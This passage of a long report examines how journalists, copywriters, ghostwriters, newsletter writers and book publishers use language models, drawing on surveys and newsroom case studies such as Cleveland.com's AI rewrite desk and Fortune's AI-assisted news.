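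Authors may divide the work this way partly because some tasks are easier to check. An author can run a piece of code and see whether the chart appears, although they may miss a subtle error in the data. A false claim about causes is harder to catch. One author said that a model's reasoning can look "very logical" until a second reading. Authors also said they protected the narrative because it expressed their intentions and because they were responsible for what they told the public.

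Delegation changed the authors' work more than it reduced it. They spent less time producing material and more time checking it. One checked that each source a model offered had a real link and supported the conclusion. Another had to revise repeatedly because the model "changes the tone". A third missed "part of the joy" of revising their own work because they had become a reviewer of the model's output.

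These authors prefer to delegate execution, which for a data story mostly means writing code. That would not suit every writer. For a novelist who carefully shapes each sentence, execution means writing the prose, which is the part of the book that matters most to them.

### Would a better model change what writers keep?

If writers keep a task mainly because checking a model's work takes a lot of effort, a better model should lead them to delegate it somewhat more often, but the change should be smaller than if quality were the only barrier. More reliable models need less correction, but a novelist still has to read a chapter before publishing it under her name, unless she comes to trust the model enough to skip that step.

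The best test would be to follow the same writers through several generations of models and record which tasks they delegate on which projects, but none of these studies did this. Surveys show that more copywriters use AI than two years ago, which fits the quality explanation, but many of them also had clients or employers who required it. The digital comics authors who wanted to delegate less after trying AI complained that the results were unoriginal and that they were no longer thinking for themselves, so their change of mind doesn't settle the question either.

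Another test is whether writers remain reluctant to delegate when AI writes well. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) came close to this test in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*. They interviewed 21 writers, nearly all from creative-writing programmes, who had judged human and AI prose without knowing which was which. The writers had often preferred the AI's prose when the model had been trained on a particular author's books. After learning this, several said that the value of writing lay in its process and purpose more than in its polish. One called writing "a way of thinking" and said that AI took away what the process gives a writer. Another began looking for "the thing that is mine alone".

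The writers' answers suggest that they keep tasks more for ownership and enjoyment than for quality. However, the researchers recorded what the writers said, not what they delegated afterwards. The writers also stressed process just after learning that quality no longer set them apart, so they may have been looking for another way to justify a preference they already had. Other writers' reasons for keeping a task may be partly rationalisations too.

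Dialogue would make a good test case. Scriptwriters complained about model-written dialogue in 2022 and were still complaining about a 2025 model, so in their view the quality was still too low. Researchers could ask scriptwriters to rate lines from a current model without telling them who wrote the lines, then see what they do with the ones they rate highly. If the scriptwriters use those lines, quality was probably the obstacle. If they rewrite them despite finding nothing wrong, ownership or enjoyment is the more likely explanation.

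Money could change what writers delegate. Some writers Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed thought that colleagues who failed to get published while AI-generated books sold well might start using AI despite being uneasy about it.

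## How do newsrooms draft with language models?

Most journalists who use language models write their articles themselves and use the models for supporting tasks, such as transcribing interviews. A few newsrooms now let a model write the first draft, mainly of short, routine stories. Their editors think reporters don't need to write the first draft themselves. Most of the novelists in Collett's survey strongly disliked the idea of having a model write even short passages.

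### From the interview to the finished story

Suppose a reporter on a local paper hears that the council plans to close the town's swimming pool. A language model, or a related program, could help her at seven points:

- *Transcription:* software turns her recorded interview with the pool's manager into text.
- *Document search:* a model finds the pages of a 300-page budget that mention the pool.
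- *Translation:* a swimming club sends a statement in Polish, and a model puts it into English.
- *Summary:* a model condenses an engineer's report on the roof into a paragraph.
- *First draft:* a model turns her notes into 500 words.
- *Headline:* a model offers ten, and she picks one.
- *Copy-editing:* a model corrects her spelling and notices that the article gives two different ages for the pool.

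Of these tasks, only writing the first draft leaves most of the wording to the model. Readers may also see the model's words if it translates the club's statement and the reporter quotes that translation.

The best evidence on how often journalists do these things is *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, a report from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford. The institute surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 British journalists between August and November 2024. It found that 56% used AI for their work at least once a week and 16% had never used it. The researchers counted simple rule-based automation as AI, so some of these users may never have used a language model.

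Two newer surveys come from companies that serve the public relations industry. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) presents Cision's survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets. The share who use no AI tools fell from 33% to 21% in a year. Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* reports that 54% of 803 journalists in Australia used generative AI in January 2026, up from 37% in 2024.

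| Task | UK, 2024 | 19 markets, 2026 | Australia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 49% | 41%, including summaries of interviews | 46% |
| Summarising documents | – | – | 50% |
| Translation | 33% | – | – |
| Copy-editing or proofreading | 30% | – | 39% |
| Research | 22% | 43%, including fact-checking | 45% |
| Brainstorming | 16% | 48%, including headlines | – |
| Headlines and other parts of articles | 16% | – | – |
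| Fact-checking | 12% | – | – |
| First drafts | 10% | – | – |

A dash means there is no separate figure. The columns are not easily comparable. The British figures are percentages of all journalists, and count those who use AI for a task at least monthly. The Australian figures are probably percentages of AI users only, since otherwise nearly every AI user in the sample would have to summarise documents with it. If so, about 27% of all the Australian journalists use AI to summarise documents.

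One British journalist in ten had AI write first drafts at least monthly. The higher figure for journalists in Bernoff's survey also counts occasional use and single paragraphs. The share has probably risen since 2024, as overall use has. Abramo infers from the three most common uses that "the story itself remains firmly in human hands", which he finds reassuring, but a task can be widespread without being in the top three. In a Digiday survey, 47% of publishing professionals said their companies use generative AI for editorial content creation, though a company counts as a user even if only one team drafts this way.

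The Reuters Institute suggests that some British journalists do not feel comfortable telling colleagues they use AI. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks for which journalists used AI themselves, but only eighth among those for which they had seen their newsroom use it. Daily use was more common among managers, who decide whether reporters should draft with a model. Of the journalists with the most managerial authority, 18% used AI every day, three times the share among those with limited editorial responsibility.

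### Cleveland.com's rewrite desk

Newspapers once had rewrite desks, where a journalist took calls from reporters in the field and turned their notes into prose. Cleveland.com, which shares a newsroom with Ohio's largest newspaper, the Plain Dealer, revived the idea in January 2026 with a language model doing the writing. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) and Oremus and Nover (2026), in *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*, a Washington Post report, describe the same procedure:

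1. A reporter gathers the facts and sends her notes and quotations to Joshua Newman, the paper's "AI rewrite specialist".
2. Newman prompts an in-house version of ChatGPT to write a full draft.
3. He checks and edits the draft.
4. The reporter reviews it before publication.

The desk mostly handles brief stories from three suburban counties. Hannah Drown, who covers one of them, sent the desk notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers and got back a 600-word article. She told the Post that she still outlines the story and decides what the news is. In Flower and Hayes's terms, she delegates the translating and keeps the planning. For other stories, reporters do much less and sometimes only forward a press release.

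The newsroom needed the desk partly because it had already adopted programs that search for story leads, and these found so many that reporters spent more time typing than ever. Chris Quinn, the editor, now says that removing writing from reporters' workloads has freed "an extra workday for them each week", which they are supposed to spend meeting people. Kennedy (2026) quotes the column in which Quinn says this.

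Accounts of the desk's effect on output are hard to reconcile. Leila Atassi, who oversees it, told CJR that reporters produce the same number of stories a week as before. Quinn told the Post that the reporters covering the suburban counties must now file four a day. Perhaps Atassi meant the newsroom as a whole, but filing four stories a day would leave those reporters little time to meet sources such as the police chief in person. The extra day is the editors' own estimate.

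The newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, and nearly all of that decline happened before the desk existed. Quinn says he does not want to cut jobs and that AI is helping him keep staff.

The model gets quotations wrong more often than anything else. In February Atassi said that the checks had caught every such error before publication. Four current and former journalists who spoke anonymously to Oremus and Nover were less confident. One said that the paper published generated stories with minimal guardrails, which Quinn denied. Another had received a performance review criticising them for using too little AI, though they had tried to use it.

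In September, reporter Kaitlin Durbin accused Cleveland.com of publishing an AI-generated article under her name without her knowledge or approval. Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline* (2026) quotes the accusation from Futurism. Quinn's claim that reporters have the final say depends on the fourth step, which the paper skipped if Durbin is right.

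### Business Insider's two arrangements

Business Insider lets its journalists draft with a model, so the same journalist can gather the facts, prompt the model and rework the result. In September 2025 its editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, sent staff a memo on AI, which Darcy (2025) first reported in *Business Insider and the Bots*. According to Hart, in *Business Insider reportedly says journalists can use AI to write drafts*, few outlets had formally allowed this much.

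In December the site began a month-long trial of a different method, the Business Insider AI News Desk. Heller's announcement appears in *Business Insider launching AI pilot for “quick news stories”* (Roush, 2025). Staff selected a piece of news and relevant archive articles, a customised version of ChatGPT wrote a story from that material alone, and an editor edited it. The site aimed for a few stories a day, including obituaries of chief executives and reports of lottery jackpots.

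These stories require no new reporting. In TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*, Heller said the desk covers news for which more reporting would not "add a ton of value". Restricting the model to the site's own articles should reduce invention, and it gives the editor specific text to check the draft against. It does not help if an old article was wrong or is out of date.

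The company had laid off a fifth of its staff in May 2025, just before its chief executive announced that it was going "all-in on AI". The order of events does not prove that a model took over anyone's work, and the layoffs came months before the AI desk. But Mathias Döpfner, who runs the parent company, Axel Springer, later told the newsroom that AI would replace some jobs, according to The NewsGuild's *Business Insider attempts AI reporter, human journalists push back*. (The NewsGuild is the largest American journalists' union.)

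By September 2025, Business Insider was allowing its staff to draft with AI. A month earlier, it had removed two personal essays by a freelancer, "Margaux Blanchard", that appeared to be AI-written. The site said it removed them after failing to verify who the author was, which makes the two decisions easier to reconcile. An editor can question a staff journalist about a draft, even if AI wrote it.

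### One man at Fortune

Fortune rehired a former editor, Nick Lichtenberg, in the summer of 2025 to "test ways to use AI to deliver breaking news faster", according to a memo quoted in Semafor's *Fortune and Axios warm to AI* (2025). He often uploads a press release or an analyst's note, prompts a model for an article, then edits and publishes it. He produced more stories in six months than any colleague did in a year, and AI-assisted stories brought in nearly 20% of Fortune's web traffic in the second half of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal profile summarised in Roush's *This Fortune journalist is cranking out content using AI* (2026).

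Lichtenberg describes a smaller writing role for the model than the Journal does. In the Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, he says that AI gathers quotations and statistics, while the voice and interpretation should be at least half his. The Journal describes the model producing the article and Lichtenberg editing it. Both accounts could be true of different stories, since he has also written long features for which AI handled only the transcripts and outline.

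Cleveland.com splits the prompting and the reporting between two people, who both check the draft. Lichtenberg does nearly everything himself. He calls himself the last human judgment on every word, and he compares documents at "hyper-speed" to make sure that numbers and quotations match. He admits that his brain sometimes gets tired and that he has had "AI brain fry", fatigue from monitoring many outputs. He may cope better than most because he checked hundreds of statistics a day before he had a language model. Fortune laid off staff about three weeks after he returned. He finds it hard to see a connection, and three weeks does seem too short for his experiment to have caused the cuts.

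### Norway's "quotation story machine"

Four of Norway's largest news organisations expected AI to transform their coverage of the 2025 parliamentary election. For *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) interviewed nine managers and journalists from these organisations over ten months. Most plans for election chatbots and live fact-checking failed in testing, but journalists increasingly used models behind the scenes. Journalists at the tabloid VG had to run any new idea past an AI before discussing it with a colleague.

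Dagbladet, another tabloid, has what its AI manager called a "quotation story machine". A reporter enters an article from an outlet such as the Daily Mail, gets a Norwegian draft in seconds, then corrects and posts it. Some reporters have produced three such stories in an evening while doing work the manager considered more important. These stories are often the most read of the day. The reporter can easily check that the draft matches the original article, but can't easily check whether that article was right.

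Mistakes can get through when the person checking a model's output lacks expertise. The broadcaster TV2 gave a student intern its election quiz, which matches voters to parties, and she used two AI tools to search and summarise the party programmes. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong to her but did not always question the others, and the quiz ended up with four or five errors. She also missed the slant in a generated question that used "working capital", a phrase favoured by opponents of Norway's wealth tax. An economics journalist caught it.

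At the public broadcaster NRK, the most experienced quiz maker in the group stopped using the tool because correcting its output took longer than doing the work himself. NRK had already enlarged the quiz, expecting AI to help, and this left him with "an insane amount of work".

Reisjå and Løvlie see a trap in this. Newsrooms rely on experienced journalists to catch a model's errors, but if models do the routine work, fewer journalists will gain the experience. Their interviews support the first half better than the second. Ten months is too short to watch anybody's expertise decline, and the intern was inexperienced to begin with. (Reisjå was on leave from NRK during the research, which helped her get access but may also have coloured her view.)

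### Rewriting what reporters have already published

McClatchy, an American chain of 30 newspapers, uses a model mainly after the reporter has finished writing. Its "Content Scaling Agent", which runs on Claude, rewrites staff articles for other lengths, formats and audiences. In *WHAT WE'RE READING*, Phillips quotes a union newspaper's account of one result. A Tacoma reporter had written a feature about a man who takes his golden retriever out in a motorcycle sidecar, and a colleague found a "choppy and charmless" version without the reporter's name.

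The Sacramento Bee's newsroom learned of the AI tool only when an editor asked a reporter to review a generated summary, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*. Reporters across the McClatchy chain demanded that the company keep their names off AI-generated articles, and many papers used editors' names instead. Several unions also filed grievances because their contracts require notice of new technology.

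In September 2026 McClatchy laid off at least 90 unionised staff, including 10 of the 18 reporters at the Idaho Statesman. It told the Idaho union that inability to pay wages was not the reason. Reporters understandably connect the layoffs with the company's spending on AI. But a tool that rewrites articles cannot replace the people who report them, and it has less to rewrite when McClatchy employs fewer reporters.

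USA TODAY Co. put a chatbot, DeeperDive, on its newspapers' websites to summarise their coverage for readers. In October the chatbot replaced a murder suspect's name with that of the reporter covering the case, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). The union, which is a party to the dispute and picked its worst example, complains that nobody checks the summaries before readers see them. Anyone who compared this one with the article would have noticed the mistake within seconds.

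### Can reporters spare the writing?

Quinn argues that a small newsroom needs its reporters out gathering information, and that a model can write up a routine story. Gina Chua, a journalist who directs a centre at the City University of New York, largely agrees about simple stories. She told CJR that they will not win prizes but will inform people reasonably well, especially if a person looks at them first. The old rewrite desks also separated reporting from writing. A columnist for Fast Company Middle East made a similar point about reporters who work in teams.

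Critics reply that reporters find the gaps in a story by writing it. In the swimming pool story, the reporter writes that closure will save the council £200,000 a year. To write the next sentence she needs to know what demolition would cost, realises that she never asked, and phones to find out. A model with the same notes can write a smooth paragraph that leaves demolition out, and a fact-check would miss the omission because nothing in the paragraph contradicts the notes.

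Some creative writers also object that a model does their thinking for them, but a reporter who skips that thinking can miss a fact. This matters less in a story about an ice-carving festival than in one about a disputed land deal. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies AI and journalism at Northwestern University, told the Post that models struggle to judge whether a source is credible and what a story's main point should be. He thinks that if Cleveland's paper relies on them for much of its writing, readers may learn what happened but not why it mattered.

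Drown's practice partly addresses this, because she outlines her stories before the model drafts them and could notice while outlining that something is missing. Newman can also call a reporter with questions, as a human rewrite man would have done. Both safeguards depend on having time, and neither helps much with a story that began as a forwarded press release. A useful test would be to have reporters write up half their stories and send the other half to the desk, then count how often each method led to another call to a source.

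A Plain Dealer journalist told Oremus and Nover that the system deprives younger colleagues of practice. Quinn has suggested giving the rewrite job to new graduates so that they learn what makes a good story. They would see many drafts in that job, but they would mostly be fixing them instead of writing their own.

The unions' demands concern jobs and consent as much as the value of writing. The Seattle Times has agreed that AI will not interview sources or write stories, but *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections* (Kaste, 2026) reports the union's complaint that copy editors and photographers have no such protection. In November, Reuters journalists authorised a strike partly over AI, according to *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages* (Culpepper, 2026). Some managers also refuse to let AI write the draft. The New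 York Times lets staff use AI to brainstorm headlines and search huge collections of documents, but its head of AI initiatives told TheWrap that the published article is a "red line".

### What a reporter's notes can and cannot catch

A reporter can check a generated draft against her notes, recordings and documents, but a novelist has no comparable way to check whether a character would leave his father's house without his coat. Flat prose also does less harm to a news story than to a novel. "The council will vote on Tuesday" is an adequate sentence if the vote is on Tuesday.

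Some drafting is safer to delegate in news than in fiction, especially a short news story based on a single reliable document, because someone can look up the correct names, dates, sums and quotations. A novelist can let a model invent a detail such as an estate agent's card in a fruit bowl, but any detail a model invents for a news story is an error.

Checking each sentence against the notes will not reveal omissions or show that the draft leads with the wrong fact. It also will not catch a false claim in the original press release, or a loaded phrase like "working capital" if the checker does not recognise it as loaded. The reporter who did the interviews is usually best placed to notice these problems. She may remember that the pool's manager hesitated before saying the roof was unsafe, even if she never wrote that down.

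## How do copywriters, ghostwriters and newsletter writers use language models?

Copywriters and ghostwriters write text that appears under a company's or a client's name. Most writers who work for clients use language models, and many have a model write the first draft. Newsletter writers, who publish under their own names, use models less, and mostly for research, ideas and proofreading.

### First drafts in communications work

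In November and December 2025, Aarhus University's centre TEXT surveyed 155 Danish communication professionals, mainly consultants, speechwriters, copywriters, press advisers, journalists and communication managers. They had worked in the field for 18 years on average, and 92% used AI at work. Research was the most common use, at 71%, while 49% used AI for first drafts, 35% for emails and 32% for social media posts.

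Hardly any respondents used a model's text unedited. Fifty-nine percent said they almost always edited it extensively, and only 9% had much confidence in its reliability. One wrote that AI "can help with 80%" but did not trust its facts. The centre reached these people through Rhetor, a rhetoric consultancy, and 71% had already had some training in AI, so they may be keener on it than other Danes in similar jobs.

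Most other surveys of this kind of work come from companies with something to sell. Muck Rack, which sells press-monitoring software, surveyed 1,013 public relations professionals at the end of 2024. Axios' *PR professionals have tripled AI use since 2023* (2025) reports that three quarters used generative AI, most often for brainstorming (82%) and first drafts (72%). The figures for these two uses are probably percentages of AI users, in which case about 54% of all respondents used a model for first drafts.

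Commercial interests, small samples and broad categories limit the weakest of these surveys. RightBlogger's *AI Blogging Statistics 2026* (2026) found that 59% of bloggers use AI for first drafts, but the company sells AI tools to bloggers and surveyed only 81 people from its own audience. The newsletter platform Kit's *AI Creator Economy Report* gives 82.7% for "writing or editing content", a category that includes both correcting a comma and generating a newsletter.

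### Orbit Media's bloggers since 2023

Orbit Media, a marketing agency, has surveyed bloggers and content marketers (people who write articles meant to attract customers) every year since 2014 and has asked about AI tasks since 2023. The table combines Orbit Media's *The Most Effective AI Uses for Content Marketing in 2025* (2025) with earlier figures from Holwerda's *Annual Blogger Survey 2024* (2025) and the newsletter Zero to Unicorn. A dash means these sources give no figure.

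| Use of AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| Generating ideas | 43% | 54% | – |
| Writing headlines | 29% | 41% | – |
| Outlining | 28% | 40% | – |
| Writing first drafts | – | 25% | – |
| Suggesting edits | 22% | 40% | about 67% |
| Writing complete articles | 3% | 6% | about 10% |

Among marketers, every use of language models with figures for more than one year grew. By 2025, suggesting edits had overtaken generating ideas as the most common use. The share who delegated complete articles grew at about the same rate, but it started so low that it reached only one in ten.

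Growth then stalled. Orbit Media's *Blogging Statistics 2026* (2026) found that 92.4% of 1,042 content marketers used AI, nearly as many as the year before, but that almost every use had become less common. Orbit Media thinks marketers had been experimenting and are now pulling back.

Survey answers about editing depend a good deal on how the questions are worded. Nanji's *Is AI Effective for Editing Blog Content?* reports that only 16% of the 2025 respondents said they used AI to edit their blog content, although two thirds had it suggest edits on at least some of their marketing material. A marketer may well ask a model for suggestions and still consider a colleague her editor.

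Orbit Media also asks respondents whether their blogs deliver "strong results". Marketers who had AI write complete drafts were less likely than average to report strong results in 2025, but slightly more likely in 2026 (17%, compared with an average of 14%). Those who used AI for editing went from above average to below it. Only about 80 people had AI write complete articles in 2025, so these reversals could easily be due to chance, and it would be unwise to choose which tasks to delegate based on them.

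### Newsletters under the writer's own name

Substack, a platform where writers sell newsletters by subscription, surveyed about 2,000 of its publishers in 2025. Respondents included artists and podcasters as well as writers, and 70% ran paid newsletters. Of all respondents, 45.4% used AI, 52.6% did not, and the rest were unsure.

Net Influencer's *Substack Publishers Favor AI for Research and Productivity Over Content Creation* lists research (64.5%), proofreading (62.9%) and ideas (61.8%) as the leading tasks among Substack publishers who use AI. Images were the most common thing they generated, at 41%. When Substack asked users how much of their output over the past three months was AI-generated, most said none or very little, though a small group said every post contained some. One publisher worried that with AI he would lose the voice and the personal story that his readers subscribe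 for.

Substack offers its publishers AI tools for making images, video clips and transcripts, but it also depends on readers who will pay to hear from a particular person. Its publishers depend on those readers too, which gives them a reason to play down their use of generated text. That reason may be stronger now that Substack has introduced an AI-detection tool. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt* covers the tool and writers' objections to it.

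Some prominent newsletter writers delegate drafting. In an interview that Roush (2026) excerpts, Ian Krietzberg says that the technology journalists Alex Heath and Casey Newton reportedly use AI for transcription, research and "even drafting copy". Heath dictates his ideas to Claude, which writes a draft using his earlier articles and written rules about his style.

### A ghostwritten article, from interview to approval

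In an invented case, Helen Marsh runs a lift repair company and hires a ghostwriter for an article on why the company stopped charging extra for night call-outs.

1. *Interview.* He talks to her for an hour and records it. She mentions a widower who sat in a stuck lift until morning to avoid the fee.
2. *Transcription.* Software turns the recording into text.
3. *Outline.* He gives a model the transcript and two of her speeches. The outline it returns opens with the state of the industry and leaves the widower for the fourth section. He moves the widower to the top.
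4. *Draft.* The model writes 1,200 words, beginning "Trust is the foundation of every customer relationship." He replaces that with what she said on the recording, "We were charging people for being stuck," and rewrites much of the rest in the same blunt manner.
5. *Approval.* She cuts a remark about a competitor, and the article goes out under her name.

| Stage | What he delegates | A likely error | Who can catch it |
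|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Nothing | Helen misremembers the year | Helen, or the writer if he checks company records |
| Transcription | All of it | "Fifteen engineers" becomes "fifty" | The writer, by replaying the recording |
| Outline | The first proposal | The best story is buried | The writer |
| Draft | Most of the first wording | A quotation Helen never gave | The writer, from the recording |
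| Approval | Nothing | The article promises something the firm can't deliver | Helen |

*AI Is Changing Ghostwriting, and Other Top Takeaways* (Rafter, 2025) reports on a conference of nearly 200 ghostwriters, agents and publishers. Almost all the ghostwriters who spoke there record their interviews, and most use AI to transcribe them. A few type up the recordings themselves, because listening closely helps them pick up the client's voice. The business writer in ContentGrip's *How a B2B content writer turned 25 executive interviews* also has ChatGPT analyse the transcripts and pull out quotations.

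Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI Guidelines for Ghostwriting* (2026), by a working group that included Bernoff, holds the writer and the client jointly responsible for accuracy, however they produced the text. It tells writers to check quotations against the original audio, since both transcription software and language models get them wrong. The guidelines are not legally binding, so a contract would have to settle who pays for a mistake, but the public will blame the client, whose name is on the article.

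The ghostwriter David Johnson-Igra has turned steps three and four into a product. *After AI stole his clients, one Big Tech ghostwriter is using AI* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes how he feeds an executive's interviews, past posts and figures on how those posts performed into a database connected to a language model. When the executive wants to write on a topic, the system finds everything she has said about it, and the model can write a draft, which he edits. The client owns the system and pays him to run it. He has apparently accepted the risk that she could presumably hire someone cheaper to run it later.

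### Do ghostwriters really draft with a model?

Johnson-Igra's openness is unusual. According to Rafter, every ghostwriter at the conference who used AI said that writing was the one thing they did not use it for. Gotham Ghostwriters' *How Ghosts are Mastering AI* (2025) reports that speakers there called AI's prose "terrible" and "horrendous", but recommended AI for transcription, research, feedback and brainstorming. Yet in Bernoff's survey, which was discussed at the same conference, just over half of the ghostwriters who used AI had it draft text.

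Someone who occasionally generates a rough paragraph would count towards that figure but may not think of it as letting AI write. Ghostwriters also had good reason to be careful about what they said in a room full of agents and publishers. The anonymous survey answers are probably more accurate about how many ghostwriters have ever tried generating text with AI. They do not show that models draft whole books. Johnson-Igra's clients mostly want blog and LinkedIn posts, which are far shorter and easier to check.

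### Why client work lends itself to drafting

In Bernoff's survey, content marketers and ghostwriters were more likely than fiction authors to have a model draft text. One likely reason is that they write in someone else's voice. Ghostwriters commonly keep a guide to how each executive talks, which they can also give to a model as instructions. The client also assumes ownership of the work, according to a USC Dornsife article on the history of ghostwriting, so a ghostwriter may worry less than a novelist that using a model makes the work less their own.

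The need to capture a client's voice also limits how much a ghostwriter can delegate. Clients pay mainly for that, and a model's default prose has no distinctive voice. This is a reason to rewrite generated drafts heavily, as the Danish professionals say they do.

Writing that follows a standard form is also easier to delegate. A press release gives the news in its first sentence and ends with a paragraph about the company. Another standard form is the how-to article, which 74% of the bloggers in Orbit Media's 2024 survey published. Models have been trained on many examples of both, and a copywriter can quickly tell whether a draft has the right parts in the right order.

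Clients often care more about getting the text soon than about its quality. In Bernoff's article for the publishers' association IBPA, one speechwriter complained that clients and readers often do not mind how good or accurate the writing is, "just that it's done." A copywriter paid a fixed fee per article also earns more per hour by finishing sooner.

Finally, a dull product description doesn't harm the reputation of a writer nobody can identify. Many of Substack's publishers also write short nonfiction for the web, but they sign it, and few of them generate much of their text with AI. Signing the work can't be the whole explanation, though, because the share using AI was 64 percentage points higher among Substack's technology publishers than among its literary ones, and both groups have their own readers to lose. None of these surveys asked people why they delegate drafting, so the reasons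 are inferences from comparisons like this one.

### Clients who want a human writer

Johnson-Igra lost every client within a few weeks in April 2025. He suspects that they had started using AI instead, but he can't prove it, and the technology industry was also cutting budgets. New clients approached him once people began to complain about "AI slop", meaning careless generated text. He sold them a system that drafts with AI, so clients who dislike slop don't necessarily object to using a language model.

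Other clients do seem to want a human writer. *Has AI Created a Demand for Human Ghostwriters?* (Holtz and Hobson, 2026) discusses a Financial Times report that the amount of slop on LinkedIn has led to a surge of interest in human ghostwriters. People who buy a book as a status symbol also have little reason to economise on the writing. *The Ultra-Rich's Latest Status Symbol?* (Stein, 2026) reports that wealthy people are paying six-figure sums for biographies of themselves, and that Walter Isaacson, the biographer of Steve Jobs, has gone into the business.

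Demand at the top can rise while the trade as a whole shrinks, and many freelancers told Bernoff that demand for their work had fallen. An interviewee in Quick and Dirty Tips expects cheap articles written to rank in search engines to suffer most and mid-level writers to become prompters and editors. The interviewee expects people to keep doing expensive ghostwriting, because its value lies in developing ideas and drawing out stories before the writing starts. That is plausible, though those who call expensive ghostwriting safe often sell it themselves.

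A client may also forbid the use of AI for confidentiality, since interviews for a memoir or business book can contain things she would never publish. Speakers at the ghostwriters' conference warned against uploading confidential client material to AI services.

However, a blanket ban is hard to obey because, as the ghostwriting guidelines point out, grammar checkers and web search now contain AI. The guidelines instead offer a checklist of AI uses, ordered roughly by how likely clients are to object, from transcribing interviews to generating text that nobody will revise. Helen could, for example, allow transcription and search but rule out drafts. Suggesting titles is in the most contentious group, although most ghostwriters who use AI use it for that.

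The guidelines also require clients to disclose their own use of AI, because some now bring a generated manuscript and ask the ghostwriter to fix it. In *Should you use AI to create a draft for your ghostwriter?*, Bernoff finds these drafts better organised than the usual notes, but they may contain invented facts and other people's ideas, and they don't sound like the client. He advises rewriting every sentence, partly because generated text is not eligible for copyright, and warns that the client will pay nearly as much as for an ordinary job. The ghostwriter also still needs to interview the client, who might not think to include important details in a prompt, as Helen might not have mentioned the widower.

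## What do publishing houses use language models for?

Publishing houses use language models mostly for marketing, office work and metadata (the categories, keywords and descriptions that shops use to list a book). In *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, the publishing journalist Jane Friedman (2026) reports that every major publisher now uses AI in its normal business operations. There is much less evidence about the use of language models to work on the books themselves, and a good deal of it comes from anonymous employees and authors.

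### The Book Industry Study Group's surveys

In the summer of 2025 the Book Industry Study Group (BISG), an American trade association, and BookNet Canada surveyed 559 people in the North American book trade. Publishers Weekly reports that 48% said their organisation used AI, while 34% said theirs did not use it at all. The rest were presumably unsure.

The 34% is not the share of publishing houses that avoid AI, because librarians, booksellers, manufacturers, consultants and service companies also answered the survey. It is also a share of people, so ten employees of one large house would count ten times as much as the owner of a small press.

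BookNet Canada found that administrative work and marketing were organisations' most common uses of AI, at 29% each, followed by data analysis at 21%. Editorial work was also among the top four uses, at about a fifth of respondents or fewer. "Editorial" could mean anything from finding repeated words to assessing a manuscript. Only 4% reported using AI for translation.

A second survey in 2026 drew 771 responses. BISG's *AI in Publishing 2026* (2026) gives the share whose organisation uses AI as 63%, up 15 points, but the share who use it themselves fell from 46% to 38%. The two trends are compatible, since an editor who never opens a chatbot may know that the marketing department has one. The second survey may also have reached a different mix of people. Literatur & Technologie's *KI im Buchmarkt 2026*, a German summary, breaks down the organisations' use:

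| Type or size of organisation | Uses AI, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Libraries | 71% |
| Publishers | 61% |
| Independent bookshops | 11% |
| More than 100 employees | 88% |
| 51 to 100 employees | 64% |
| 2 to 10 employees | about 42% |

An organisation's size seems to matter more than whether it publishes books or lends them. In organisations with more than 100 employees, management was driving AI adoption in 61% of cases and individual teams in only 10%. Many employees described a quiet pressure to use the tools without training or knowing clearly what they were for. Friedman notes that publishers reported more use than before for marketing, optimising metadata and titles, and administrative work.

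### What staff told Wired

The surveys do not name any publishing houses, but Wired did in two October 2026 investigations of the "Big Five", the largest American trade publishers: Penguin Random House, HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster, Hachette and Macmillan.

For the first investigation, Wired interviewed more than two dozen workers, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. Bot Mutiny's *HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette Staff Say Publishers Quietly Use AI* (2026) summarises their accounts. They said their employers used Claude, ChatGPT and similar models to produce emails to agents, back-cover text, publicity, cover designs and other marketing material. The publishers did not tell the public or ask the authors, and the orders to use the models often came from executives. The second investigation, described in The A.V. Club's *Read This*, drew on employees of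 all five houses and on bestselling authors, who also spoke anonymously.

The anonymous accounts from rival houses resemble each other, and the companies have confirmed parts of them, though outsiders can't easily check any single account. Simon & Schuster told Wired that staff in every department have access to a few approved AI tools but don't have to use them. HarperCollins did not respond.

In several accounts, executives bought software before they knew which tasks it would do. A HarperCollins employee said the company's leaders had acquired Claude licences and then "realized they didn't know how to implement them". The company "voluntold" dozens of people to become "AI Champions" and find uses for the tools at monthly meetings. Simon & Schuster staff said their company offered $10,000 for the best idea in May 2024 and later eased off because employees kept complaining.

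In 2024, Macmillan held a welcome party for a chatbot called NOA. Staff recalled that the company encouraged them to use it for emails, market research, brainstorming and writing goals for their performance reviews, none of which involved working on a manuscript. One employee found it unhelpful and counterproductive, and Macmillan eventually phased it out. Novelists who describe their methods in public mostly started using a model because they were stuck on something, such as a title or a description, whereas these employees were given the tool first and then had to find uses for it.

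The most recent dispute at Simon & Schuster is over a different kind of software, a Skan AI product that analyses how people work and looks for tasks to automate. When employees learned that the company was trying it out, they began collecting signatures against it, partly because they feared it would be used to monitor and then replace them. On 6 October the chief executive, Greg Greeley, confirmed in a memo that the company had been exploring the product but said it had not decided to use it.

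### Submissions and editing

Editors at some large publishers may use language models to write to literary agents, who submit most of the manuscripts these publishers receive. Some agents told Wired they had begun to suspect particular editors of using AI to write rejections, and employees at Simon & Schuster, HarperCollins and Hachette thought the agents were right. The employees' opinion is weaker evidence than having seen an editor do it, but staff at Simon & Schuster also described a workshop at which OpenAI's representatives recommended ChatGPT for emails to agents.

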